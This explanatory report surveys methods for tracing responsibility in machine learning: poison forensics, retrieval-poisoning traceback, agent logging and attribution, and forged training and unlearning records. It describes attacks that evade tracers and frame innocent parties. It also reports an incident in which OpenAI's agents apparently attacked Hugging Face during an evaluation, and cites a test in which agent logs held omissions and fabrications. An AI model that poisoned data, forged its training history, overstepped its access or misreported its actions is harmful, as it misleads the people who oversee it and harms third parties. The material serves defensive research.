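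It looks at groups because poisoned examples usually work together. If 300 invented loans teach the model a false rule, removing any one of them makes almost no difference. Influence functions, which score examples one at a time, therefore did badly when Shan and colleagues tried them. On a small image dataset, precision (the share of flagged examples that were poisoned) and recall were both below 69%. On a large one, the computation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

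Each round of the method has three steps:

1. The tracer computes, for every remaining training example, how the model's final layer would have to change to forget it. In practice, this is the gradient of the loss when a label meaning "no knowledge", with equal probability for every class, replaces the example's real label. Examples with similar gradients have similar effects on the model, and the tracer sorts them into two clusters.
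2. It makes the model forget one cluster. Retraining from scratch would be slow, so it trains the existing model a little further, until the model gives equal probabilities on the cluster's examples while still getting the rest of the training data right.
3. It checks whether the attack still works. If so, the cluster was innocent, and the tracer discards it and starts the next round with what is left.

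For the check in the last step, let F be the original model, F⁻ the model after forgetting the cluster, x the input that went wrong and y the wrong label. The loss ℓ is low when a model is confident in y. The tracer treats the cluster as innocent if

ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y),

which means that the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before. In one experiment the loss started at 0.09. It fell to 0.02 after the model forgot an innocent cluster and rose to 6.91 after it forgot a poisoned one, so the two were easy to tell apart. The process stops when the tracer cannot discard anything more, and it reports the remaining examples as the poison.

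Shan and colleagues tested the method on six attacks, using four image datasets and one malware dataset. The adversary could mislabel the poisoned examples in three of the attacks but had to keep the labels correct in the other three. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in every test. A defence they adapted for tracing found none of the poison in an attack that used real eyeglasses as the trigger. The poisoned examples their own method missed in that attack were mostly ineffective. Removing them lowered the attack's success rate by only 0.08%, compared with 1.02% when a random set of poisoned examples of the same size was removed.

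They also tested adversaries who knew how the tracer worked. These adversaries made poisoned examples resemble innocent ones, added decoys to fill the space between the two groups, split the poison into separate clusters, or combined two attacks in one input. Shan and colleagues say that the most effective countermeasure reduced precision and recall by less than 4%, but their detailed results include a larger drop in precision, from 99.8% to 94.1%, when a face recognition model's training data contained 10,000 decoys.

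The decoys also reduced the attack's own success rate, from 99.8% to 21%. This pattern recurred in most of the evasion tests, and it is the best evidence for the method because it suggests that hard-to-trace poison also tends to be weak. But a 21% success rate may be enough for some adversaries, such as a fraudster who can apply for a loan under many names.

All these results assume that the model's owner or a trusted third party runs the tracer, and that the adversary controls at most half of the training data and nothing else in the training process.

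### From guilty examples to guilty suppliers

The precision figures are calculated over training examples, but an accusation is made against a supplier. In one of the tests, 5,000 of 50,000 training images were poisoned. At the reported 98.9% recall and 99.5% precision, the tracer would flag about 4,945 poisoned images and 25 clean ones. Suppose that 1,000 suppliers had each delivered 50 of the images, and that 100 of them had delivered only poisoned ones. If the 25 clean images came from 25 different suppliers, an investigator who accused everyone with a flagged image would accuse 100 guilty suppliers and 25 innocent ones, which is a precision of 80% for suppliers.

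In this case the investigator could simply ignore any supplier with only a few flagged images, since guilty suppliers would have about 49 each and innocent suppliers only one. This stops working if the adversary spreads the poison thinly over many suppliers or false identities.

The rarity of guilty suppliers is a harder problem. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 suppliers are malicious, and that a tracer finds 95% of guilty suppliers and falsely accuses 1% of innocent ones. On average it accuses

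10 × 0.95 = 9.5 guilty suppliers, and
990 × 0.01 = 9.9 innocent ones.

More than half of the accused are innocent, even though the tracer classifies 99% of all suppliers correctly. For 95% of the accused to be guilty, the false accusation rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one innocent supplier in 2,000. At the original false accusation rate, but with 100 malicious suppliers, the tracer would accuse 95 guilty suppliers and 9 innocent ones. A tracer's precision therefore means little unless we know the share of guilty parties in the test. In the backdoor attacks on images that Shan and colleagues tested, 10% of the training data was poison by default.

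An investigator could wait for a second incident and accuse only suppliers that the tracer flags both times. If the errors were independent, this would leave about 9 guilty suppliers and 0.1 innocent ones. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a supplier whose honest data are unusual may look suspicious every time.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) addressed a version of this problem in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. In federated learning, several clients train a model together. Each trains on its own data and sends only its proposed changes to a central server, which combines them. Banks could train a credit model this way without sharing customer data. The paper's method, FLForensics, flags clients rather than training examples, so it doesn't need to trace examples back to their suppliers.

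The server saves the model and the clients' changes at intervals during training. When the model later misclassifies an input x as y, the server gives each client a score,

s = −Σ α ∇ℓ(x, y) · g,

where g is the change the client proposed in a saved round, α is the learning rate in that round and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. The sum runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part. A high score means that the client's changes pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

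Malicious clients get high scores, but so do honest clients with a lot of genuine data labelled y. For example, if the model wrongly approved a fraudulent application, a bank that mostly serves reliable borrowers could look guilty because it had taught the model to approve many people. FLForensics therefore computes a second score for each client, using an unrelated input with the label y. The honest bank scores high on both inputs, while a malicious client scores high only on the attacked input. Jia and colleagues proved that this separates the two groups under their definition of an attack and some further assumptions, and they report accurate tracing on five datasets. They also report that Shan and colleagues' method did less well when the training data were unbalanced. FLForensics assumes that nobody has compromised the server, which holds all the evidence.

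### Tracing poisoned text in retrieval systems

Many chatbots now use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program called a retriever searches a collection of documents for the texts most similar to a user's question, and a language model writes an answer based on them. An adversary can poison such a system without changing the model, by adding texts to the collection. For example, a few planted texts could make a chatbot falsely name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI.

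Tracing should be easier here, because the chatbot retrieves only a few texts for each question, whereas every training example may affect a trained model. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented RAGForensics, which they call the first tracing system of this kind. When a user reports a wrong answer, RAGForensics retrieves the top texts for the question again and asks a language model whether each one led to the wrong answer. It removes those that did, retrieves replacements and repeats the check until it has as many harmless texts as the chatbot normally uses. The paper reports that RAGForensics performed well against three attacks and withstood two others designed to evade it.

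About five months later, many of the same researchers reported that RAGForensics fails when an adversary disguises the link between a planted text and the answer it produces. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) describe their new system, RAGOrigin. It examines texts in batches, from most to least similar to the question, and stops after enough batches fail to reproduce the wrong answer. It then scores each examined text by averaging three measures: its similarity to the question according to the retriever, how closely its meaning matches the question, and how strongly it pushes the language model towards the wrong answer. A clustering method separates the poisoned texts from the rest, so nobody has to choose a threshold.

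The researchers tested RAGOrigin on 15 attacks and seven datasets, one of them with 16.7 million texts, and report high accuracy throughout, including against three attacks designed to evade it. This test is much broader than the first system's, but the first system had also passed its own evasion tests, so some caution about RAGOrigin is reasonable until other groups have tried to break it.

RAGOrigin also assumes that users report wrong answers honestly. A dishonest report could frame a legitimate source, because both systems look for the texts that produced the answer a user complained about. Suppose that a company dislikes a true statement about itself and reports it as an error. The texts that best support the statement would be the most likely to be flagged as poison, and the operator might delete them and drop the newspaper that published them. This attack would need no access to the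 system beyond the feedback button. Zhang and colleagues tested noisy feedback but left dishonest reports outside the paper's scope.

### Framing and denial

Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is open to a "false flag" attack, in which an adversary crafts an error that makes the tracer blame an innocent data provider. They expect this to be difficult because the adversary would need access to the training data and would have to deceive the tracer and the model at once, but they did not test the attack. They recommend that a person confirm any accusation before anyone acts on it. That would help against random mistakes, but less against a deliberate frame-up, because the person would be reviewing evidence the adversary had arranged.

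Framing is easier for someone who controls the training. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) demonstrates a closely related attack on the scores that influence functions give to training examples. Some proposed schemes use these scores to pay data suppliers more for more influential data. The adversary trains the model and computes the scores, and wants to raise the score of a chosen example.

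If this adversary published false scores, an auditor who can submit test examples could catch it, because a fixed formula determines the correct scores from the model. The adversary instead trains a different model, close to the honestly trained one and similar in accuracy, for which the same formula gives the chosen example a high score. The published scores are then computed correctly, but from a manipulated model.

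Yadav and colleagues tried this with 50 randomly chosen examples from each of three image datasets. They moved 64%, 88% and 74% of the examples to first place in the ranking while losing no more than 3% in accuracy. When they allowed a larger loss of accuracy, the best success rate was 94%. A simpler method, which gave the chosen example more weight in training, never moved one to first place. They also proved that some examples have scores that no choice of model can manipulate.

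The goal in these experiments was money, but a trainer could use the same trick to shift blame, by making an innocent supplier's records look the most influential. This is an inference, which Yadav and colleagues did not test. Their models were also small and linear, and their scores measured influence on a whole test set rather than on one bad decision. Poison Forensics works differently and might resist the attack, but it also assumes that the party holding the model and the data is honest.

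A guilty supplier can use the same result to deny what it did. If the software firm presents a trace showing that the bureau's records corrupted the credit model, the bureau can reply that the firm could have trained a model to produce that trace. To refute this, the firm would need records that prove how it trained the model, and an adversary may be able to forge those too. It would also need proof of what the bureau delivered. Shan and colleagues say nobody should assign blame without accurate, tamper-resistant information about where each example came from, and they describe providing it as an open problem.

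A signed receipt would settle part of the dispute. If the bureau signs each delivery and the firm countersigns it, the bureau cannot later claim that someone else added the invented loans, and the firm cannot add loans and blame the bureau. The bureau can still say that it passed the records on in good faith from one of its own suppliers, and the investigation would then have to start again with that supplier.

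## Can an AI agent's actions be traced to whoever is responsible?

When software passes on some of the work, more parties can claim they acted in good faith. An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as a browser, a database or an email account. Suppose an analyst at the lender asks an agent to clear a backlog of loan applications. The agent logs in as the analyst, hands the income checks to a second agent at the software firm, and writes a summary of what it did. The nurse's application is among those it refuses. The lender's log shows the analyst's account, the firm's log shows a request from the lender, and the only description of what happened in between is the agent's own summary.

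Most of the research on tracing AI agents' actions appeared in 2026 as preprints, or papers posted before peer review. Much of it has not been tested outside simulation.

### Borrowed credentials, delegated work and self-written records

Nguyen and Husain (2026) explain in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* that existing ways of proving identity fit agents badly. Certificates tie names to keys for people and machines, and login standards such as OAuth authorise applications that act for a user. But an agent delegates work on its own, and its behaviour depends on which model and instructions it is running. In one of their simulated attacks, someone swapped the model behind a university registrar's agent. The agent's key and certificate stayed the same and the new model did its job, so identity checks stopped none of the attempts. A check of the running model stopped all of them, although it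 relies on the computer that hosts the agent not falsifying its reports. Because an agent's name in a log doesn't show which model acted, Nguyen and Husain's log records the model as well.

The agent's use of the analyst's login is a separate problem. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), another preprint, describes a component that must sign every request for which an agent needs credentials. For each action, the component writes a record naming the agent, the person on whose authority it acted, the target and the outcome, and signs it with a key that the agent never holds. At the lender, these records would distinguish what the analyst did herself from what the agent did in her name. They would not show whether she wanted the nurse refused, because an instruction to clear a backlog leaves each decision to the agent.

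When agents work across organisations, even a complete trace may not identify who is responsible. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for such deployments, warns that without a shared way to verify whom each agent belongs to, a trace can end at an agent that belongs to none of the participants. It recommends that each participant sign its own agents' records. A signature commits the participant to the record's accuracy but does not prove that the recorded action happened.

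An agent's record often comes from its harness, the software that runs it. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), also a preprint, cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. Tamper-evident protection on the harness's own log flagged none of them, while a log outside the harness flagged all 28. The experiment was small, but the limitation is general because a signature cannot protect an entry that was never made. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident log for agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

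Practitioners recognise the threat too. OWASP, a group known for its lists of software security risks, includes an entry for repudiation and untraceability in its threat guide *Agentic AI* (2025). The security vendor Lasso has an entry of the same name in *The Top Agentic AI Security Threats You Need to Know in 2026*, which describes agents that make decisions without reliable logs and attackers who exploit this to hide data theft. The name covers culprits who deny the act and culprits nobody finds, but it leaves out the third way accountability fails, which is framing someone innocent.

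### A definition of agent non-repudiation

The most exact definition comes from a position paper on scientific publishing, the preprint *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026). It argues that authors should prove that their experiments produced the numbers they report. It also extends the idea to agents, where the question is whether the actions an agent or its operator later claims match those the agent took.

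Their definition starts with a designation D, a rule that selects the actions someone must account for, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of further agents. For every action x that the agent executes and that D selects, the record must contain an entry that binds together

- the identity of the agent that performed x,
- the content of x, meaning the inputs and outputs observed at the time, and
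- the position of x in the order of the session.

After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter any of these without a verifier rejecting the record and locating the altered entry.

Each part would settle a different dispute in the nurse's case. Binding identity stops the lender from blaming the software firm's agent for a refusal its own agent made. Binding content stops anyone from claiming later that the agent saw a different salary. Binding order shows whether her corrected income statement arrived before the refusal. The content guarantee covers what the system logged at the time, not whether a second run would give the same answer, because a model's outputs can vary between runs.

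A hash chain is one way to meet the definition. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and for a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same fingerprint. If eⱼ is the j-th entry, its link in the chain is

ℓⱼ = Hash(eⱼ ‖ ℓⱼ₋₁),

where ‖ means joining the two pieces of data. An independent server signs the start of the chain, which fixes D, and signs the last link when the session closes. Changing, moving or deleting an entry changes every later link, so the chain no longer ends in the value that the server signed.

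The two signatures matter as much as the hash chain. Nguyen and Husain also use a hash chain, but their log has no record of how long the chain should be, so deletions at the end go undetected. The organisation signs the entries with its own key, so anyone who holds that key could write a different history that passes every check.

Keita and Homan also require completeness, meaning that no selected action can take effect before its entry is in the record. Telling the agent to log its own actions doesn't meet this requirement, since a bug or a dishonest operator could skip the entry. The record can still contain an action that never took effect, if the system crashes after writing the entry but before acting. An entry written before the action also cannot contain its result, so a working system would presumably need a second entry for that.

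The guarantee covers only what D covers. A lender that selected only database writes would have a faultless record of the refusal but no record of the messages that led to it. The server's signature on D does, however, let an outsider see what the lender chose to leave out.

When agents create other agents, each entry records the agent that acted and the top-level agent it belongs to. A verifier can rebuild the full tree of agents from these entries and detect an attempt to hide a sub-agent's action or assign it to another parent.

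Keita and Homan built K-Veritas, a system that includes an agent log of this kind. They acknowledge that software alone cannot stop someone who controls the operating system or the hardware, and that anyone who steals the server's signing key could certify anything. The sealed records they describe in detail come from training and evaluation runs, not agent sessions, so the case for the agent version rests on the mathematics of hashing and on the system's design. The definition also requires only that an action be tied to an agent, not that the record name the person or firm responsible for that agent. A stranger whom the agent harms may never see the record.

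### Finding the account behind an unknown agent

In July 2026, it took nine days to trace an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to its probable source. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published that August, and coverage in Fortune date the attack to 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out during an evaluation.

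In *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026, preprint), Chocron, Ben Chayim and colleagues use the case to show how the evidence can be split between two parties. Hugging Face had detected and contained the attack, and OpenAI had separately noticed anomalous activity in its evaluation. They attributed the attack only when their investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI. Attribution might well have taken longer if the agents had belonged to an unknown customer, since here the company that deployed them was already investigating.

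Identifying the agents involved in the attack was a separate task from tracing it to OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

Chocron and colleagues call the first task agent attribution, which means determining who deployed an agent from an interaction that someone observed. Their method works for agents that call a model on a vendor's servers. The victim sees what the agent does but not its account, while the vendor sees the account but not what the agent does elsewhere. The method connects the two in four steps:

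1. An authority, such as a police unit or a platform's abuse team, secretly chooses a set of markers and places them in content that the agent will read.
2. It notes when the agent read the content and sends the markers and a narrow time window to the vendors.
3. Each vendor searches its logs for sessions in that window that contain enough of the markers.
4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions and looks up their accounts. It can then warn or suspend an account, or pass the result on for investigation.

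If the deployer is not trying to avoid detection, a marker can be an unusual string such as a made-up reference number. The vendor recovered every reference number the researchers put into conversations and every random identifier they put into the cyber agent's server responses. If the deployer rewrites incoming text, the researchers use features of meaning or style instead, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. A single feature is too common to identify anybody, so the authority picks k features, and the vendor reports a match when a session contains at least m of them.

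They tested this on synthetic conversations, web pages from a public archive, and an agent solving 15 hacking exercises on an isolated system. The table gives the results with five markers of meaning or style.

| Setting | Markers needed for a match | Found, no rewriting | Found, general rephrasing | Found, rewriting by someone who knows all the possible markers | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
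|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Tracing is weakest on conversations, probably because a short message carries each feature in only one or two places. More markers help. With nine, the vendor still found 84.7% of marked conversations after targeted rewriting, and the rewriting also removed more than a quarter of the names and numbers that the agent might need. A deployer who instead discarded every conversation that might match would lose 84% of unmarked conversations, at a setting where the vendor finds 79% of marked ones.

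At the rates in the table's last column, if 10,000 unrelated sessions are active in the window, the vendor would wrongly match about 150 conversations or 1,060 web sessions, alongside the one it wants. Requiring all five markers on web pages cuts the wrong matches to about 200 but finds only 86.3% of marked pages. A single search therefore produces a list of suspects, as Chocron and colleagues describe it. A second marked message would narrow the 150 conversations to about two accounts, assuming, as with suppliers flagged twice, that the errors are independent.

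The method cannot trace agents that run on their deployer's own hardware, and it needs an honest vendor. The researchers measured search speed only for exact strings and on at most 13,000 sessions, but they say a real search would cover millions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. A marker on a public page will also appear in the session of any innocent agent that reads the page at the same time.

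Even a correct match leads only to an account, whose holder is not always the culprit. Chocron and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a malicious instruction on a web page and starts sending data to an attacker. The session belongs to the account holder, but the outsider who wrote the instruction is the immediate cause.

In the Hugging Face case, someone would have had to place markers during the three days of the attack and then send the request to the right vendor. That vendor would have had to search its internal evaluations as well as its customers' sessions.

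### Framing by parties with valid keys

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) shows that an agent can be framed even when every agent's identity is known and every message carries a genuine signature. The preprint is about groups of agents that command robots or solve problems together, and all of its evidence is simulated.

In their system, each message carries its author's signature and cites the earlier messages that the author acted on. When something goes wrong, the system applies four tests from negligence law to each party. It assesses whether the party had a duty, whether it breached that duty, whether the breach made a difference, and how much harm followed. A party can therefore be found to have caused harm without being found culpable for it.

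Separating causal involvement from culpability defeats framing. An insider with a valid key can behave so that harm follows only if an innocent agent does its normal job. The innocent agent is then a real cause, because the harm would not have happened without its message. Du and Chen ran two such attacks over 600 incidents. In all 600, the victim's causal involvement rose to the maximum and every message passed verification, yet the system never found the victim culpable. It also named the attacker each time and graded the attacker's part in the framing. Du and Chen then tried to pin the framing on a harmless bystander. In all 330 attempts, the system named the true attacker and did not blame the bystander.

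They also prove the general result that, whatever a coalition with valid keys does, the system never finds a party culpable if that party's own recorded conduct met its registered duties. Another theorem shows that deleting messages can widen the range of responsibility the system reports for a culprit but cannot produce a clean acquittal, and the system flags each missing message and names its author.

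Signatures did protect against cruder attacks. Forged entries framed an innocent party in all 450 trials on an unsigned copy of the record but had no effect on the signed one. An alternative is to ask a language model to read the log and name the culprit. On 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, however, language models named someone every time, even when the instructions offered "none" as an answer, while Du and Chen's system named nobody.

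These guarantees depend on three assumptions. The first is that nobody steals a signing key. The guarantees therefore don't cover an employee who uses a colleague's unlocked computer, and an agent that works under a person's login poses nearly the same problem. The second is that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside that channel, the system missed 0.157 of the responsibility, out of a maximum of 1, but still didn't blame anyone wrongly. The third is that investigators can rerun the agents exactly. They usually can't when the models run on a vendor's servers, which leaves them with statistical evidence instead of proof.

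Du and Chen's limit on completeness holds even if all three assumptions are true. A standard of fault is sound if it clears everyone who followed the rules, and complete if it catches everyone whose wrong output caused the harm. An agent can follow every rule and still cause harm through an honest mistake. A sound standard must clear that agent and a complete one must catch it, so no standard based only on recorded conduct can be both. Du and Chen choose soundness, so their system can certify innocence from the record but will clear some agents whose errors caused the harm.

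It also matters who writes the duties. Changing the standard of duty while keeping the facts of each incident the same changed the finding of culpability in 69.8% of cases. A lender could ensure that its agent was hardly ever found at fault by registering very few duties for it.

### When no single agent was necessary

Switching off one component at a time missed most of the responsible components in the film recommender, and it fails in the same way when several agents could each have done the harm. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) use the term "attribution laundering" in *HANSARD* for spreading an act across interchangeable agents so that no single agent was necessary. Their preprint describes a reference architecture that they have not built or tested, but its measures show clearly what graded blame involves.

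Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when an investigator removes the group of agents S and reruns the events, with the remaining agents free to step in. If A is the set of all the agents, the synergy residual is

ρ = (v(A) − Σ v({a})) / v(A),

where the sum runs over the agents one at a time. Imagine that the lender has three payment agents working from one queue. The first sends a fraudulent payment, and either of the others would have sent it if the first had not. Removing any one agent changes nothing, so each v({a}) is 0, while removing all three prevents the harm, so v(A) = 1 and ρ = 1. Now imagine that one agent drafts the payment, another approves it and a third sends it. Removing any one of them prevents the harm, so ρ = (1 − 3)/1 = −2. A value near 1 indicates that the combination produced the harm, and a value of zero or below indicates that individual agents could have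 prevented it.

HANSARD also divides v(A) among the agents by Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each agent's contribution over every possible order of removing them. In both examples each agent gets a third. That seems fair for the pipeline but odd for the queue, where two of the three agents did nothing.

A separate causal test handles the queue better. The investigator keeps the two standby agents inactive, as they actually were, and then removes the first agent in the queue. This time the payment doesn't go out, so the first agent is a cause. HANSARD reports it together with the number of agents the investigator had to hold fixed, here two. Du and Chen would turn the same facts into a grade, 1/(1 + 2), or one third. Sardianos and colleagues argue that the usual formula for such grades does not apply under the definition of causation that both papers use, and they report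 only the count. Du and Chen warn that their grades are not shares and need not add up to one, so a court would misuse the number if it read "one third" as a third of the damages.

Sardianos and colleagues describe large gaps in the architecture. Companies often run spare agents for reliability, and the residual doesn't distinguish this from laundering. Nobody has calibrated the measure on mixed cases, where some agents are interchangeable and others are not. The measure also requires reruns, which may be uninformative if a vendor has silently changed the model since the incident. Sardianos and colleagues also cite a study with human subjects in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgments.

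Their rules about evidence don't depend on the residual. Reading the log supports only a hypothesis. A sealed record with proof that nothing is missing from the monitored channels supports a description of what happened, and adding reruns supports a claim about causes. To name a responsible person or organisation, an investigator also needs independent witnesses controlled by different parties, because whoever controls a record may be one of the suspects. So the lender could not use its own log, however well sealed, to blame the software firm for the nurse's refusal unless a record outside the lender's control matched it.

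## Can the origin of a model or of its output be forged?

The software firm that trained the lender's credit model also keeps its own records and may itself be a suspect. But a training log is easier to check than a log of what an agent did, because an outsider can repeat part of the training and compare the results. Some researchers have based proofs of a model's history on this idea, while others look for signs of origin in the model's behaviour or in the text it writes.

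Authenticity fails when a false claim of origin passes the check, and non-repudiation fails when the true source can explain away the evidence. The first failure can lead to the second, because the real author of a text can more easily disown a mark that anyone could have forged.

### Proving a training run by repeating it

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes a record that lets a trainer prove it did the work of training a model. In each step of training a neural network, the training procedure takes a small batch of examples, computes how the error depends on the model's numbers, called weights, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The trainer saves the weights every k steps as a checkpoint and logs which examples each step used, a signature of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales the size of each adjustment.

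To check the log, a verifier loads a checkpoint Wₜ, repeats the next k steps with the logged examples and settings, and arrives at weights W′ₜ₊ₖ. It accepts the logged checkpoint Wₜ₊ₖ if

d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) ≤ δ,

where d is a distance between sets of weights. The threshold δ is usually above zero because graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order each time and round them differently, so even an honest trainer cannot reproduce its own run exactly. It also has to be far below the distance between two models trained separately on the same data, or the check would prove nothing.

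In the standard test, the training run has 78,000 steps, made up of 200 epochs (passes through the data) of 390 steps each. Repeating all of them would take as much computation as training the model, so the verifier repeats only the largest weight updates in each epoch. Jia and colleagues expected large updates to reveal a faked history. The verifier also tests whether the first checkpoint looks like random numbers from the distribution that the trainer names. A trainer who started from an existing model must supply a proof for that model too. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and claim that its weights were a lucky random start.

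Jia and colleagues intended the training log to serve as proof when settling who owns a disputed model and when checking the work of outside contractors who do part of the training. They wanted faking a log to take at least as much work as honest training. They assumed an adversary who knows the final weights and the training data but not the random choices made during training. They showed that working backwards from the final weights takes at least as much computation as training forwards, but they did not show in general that every other way of faking a log does too.

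### Faking the history of a stolen model

Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, reported fakes that took less computation. In their main attack, the adversary picks a random-looking starting point and places evenly spaced checkpoints between it and the stolen model, so close together that neighbours differ by less than δ. The adversary then needs examples that barely change the model when the verifier trains on them. Because the next checkpoint is less than δ away, a model that does not move is still close enough to pass.

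The adversary makes such examples by changing real images very slightly until they produce almost no gradient. Adversarial examples are made in a similar way, but these changes make the model more confident in the right answer. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the changes reduced the average error measure from 0.43 to 0.04 and the squared size of the gradient from 61.13 to 0.12. A faster version of the attack adjusts all the batches between two checkpoints together.

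| Images | Steps in the honest run | Steps in a successful fake, main attack | Steps in a successful fake, faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 | 1,000 to 6,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 | 1,300 to 1,700 | 1,500 to 4,000 |
| Ten classes of ImageNet | 20,200 | 500 to 3,000 | 500 to 18,000 |

A fake proof must have enough steps to keep its checkpoints close enough together to pass, but not so many that it takes longer to produce than the honest proof. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a verifier could not catch the attack by requiring a minimum number of steps, because a fake can have about as many steps as a real run. Their figures support this for the ImageNet subset, but on the other two datasets the longest successful fake had less than a tenth of the honest run's steps.

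Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, found a larger weakness in these results. Zhang and colleagues had let the adversary choose k, the number of steps between checkpoints, although the verifier should choose it. On CIFAR-100 they used k = 100 and δ = 0.1, which lets the recomputed weights differ from the logged ones by up to a tenth of the distance between two independently trained models. When Fang and colleagues reduced both k and δ by a factor of ten, the attack no longer worked.

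They replaced it with a much simpler attack, which works because the adversary also writes down the learning rate. If the logged rate is close to zero, no example can change the model noticeably, so the adversary doesn't need to alter any images and can list random data. It only has to compute the evenly spaced checkpoints, which takes at most one forward pass (running the model once) per checkpoint. By Fang and colleagues' estimate, the main attack by Zhang and colleagues needs at least 43,100 per checkpoint with k = 100 and ten rounds of adjustment. The new attack passed even when the verifier repeated every logged update. Because it needs so little computation, the adversary could make the fake as long as an honest run, so requiring a minimum length would not stop it.

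A second attack works because the verifier checks only the largest updates. If the verifier checks five per epoch, the adversary performs five genuine training updates at a high learning rate and fabricates the rest, keeping them smaller. In the experiments, the verifier always picked the genuine updates.

Fang and colleagues also proposed a better threshold. Let g be the logged move between two checkpoints and g′ the move the verifier gets by repeating the steps. Instead of a fixed δ, the verifier uses

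δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖),

where ‖g‖ is the length of the move and α is a constant. If the learning rate is close to zero, g′ is too, so the threshold almost disappears and the logged move fails the check. They report that α = 1 stopped every attack known at the time, including their own. A threshold can only reject a step that the verifier repeats, however, and they leave open how to choose a small set of steps that would reliably expose a fake.

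All the successful attacks contain steps that no honest training run would produce. Nobody has found an efficient way to construct a genuine training run that ends at a stolen model's weights, and Fang and colleagues give some evidence that this is hard. Two training runs on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random choices ended with weights 71.5 units apart, which is more than the length of the weight vector, 55.5. They also tested single training images on a model with a different starting point, and none moved it closer to the stolen one. They believe that no efficient method exists at present, but proving this would require answers to open questions in learning theory.

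Timestamps help against thieves, because a thief's proof for the same weights will have a later date if the honest trainer registered a signed proof before the theft. But this does not help when the trainer lies about how the model was trained and nobody else claims it. The software firm, for example, could invent a history for the credit model that lists only clean loan records and omits the supplier whose data caused the trouble. A valid proof also covers only the model the firm submits, which may not be the one the lender runs.

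### False claims about training data

Suppose the nurse asks the software firm to delete her repayment history, as European data protection law may entitle her to do. The firm would have to remove her record from the training data and its influence from the model, which researchers call machine unlearning. The surest way is to retrain the model from scratch without her record, but this is expensive, so the firm might prefer to keep the old model and change the log.

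Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how it could do this, which they call forging. The adversary is the model's owner, who has every checkpoint and can reuse them. It only has to replace the batches that contained her record with others that would have produced nearly the same model parameters.

Such batches exist because each training step uses the average over its batch, and averages over large batches tend to be similar. Let b be the number of examples in a batch and σ² the total variance of the updates that single examples produce. The probability that a batch's update is at least ε away from the overall mean is then at most

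σ² / (bε²).

With σ² = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 10% for batches of 1,000 examples and 1% for batches of 10,000. As batches grow, the original and a random substitute both get closer to the same mean, and therefore to each other.

For every step that used the nurse's record, the owner draws several random batches from the remaining data, tries each one, and logs the one whose result is closest to the next saved checkpoint. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, the remaining error was about 10⁻⁶. It stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when the owner could choose from only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset.

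Forging can take more computation than retraining. If the owner tries M batches for each forged step and has to hide u records, it computes about uM gradients per epoch, whereas retraining in the standard test above takes 390. Hiding ten records with 100 candidate batches per forged step would therefore take about 1,000. The owner might still forge, because retraining also changes the model. *The Measure of Deception* (2025), a mathematical analysis of forging, lists this change and the resources needed for retraining as incentives to forge.

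Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither a model's weights nor its training log can prove that the owner deleted anything, because training with or without a given record can produce the same weights. They propose defining deletion by the procedure the owner follows and having outsiders audit it. A verifier who had saved a hash of the old model could detect that the "retrained" model was identical to it, but the owner could evade that check by training the old model a little further.

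The same method lets an owner deny ever having used a particular record. If someone uses membership inference to argue that the nurse's record was in the training data, the owner can produce a log that omits it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) examines this use of forged logs. Requiring the owner to sign the data does not prevent forgery, because the owner can forge the batches before signing them.

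### How hard is forging in practice?

Whether an error as small as 10⁻⁶ reveals the forgery depends on how large the error of an honest log would be, which Thudi and colleagues left open. In the first major reply, Baluta and colleagues argued that computer arithmetic is deterministic, so a verifier can demand an error of exactly zero, and they proved that the existing forging methods cannot achieve this. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) summarises their argument.

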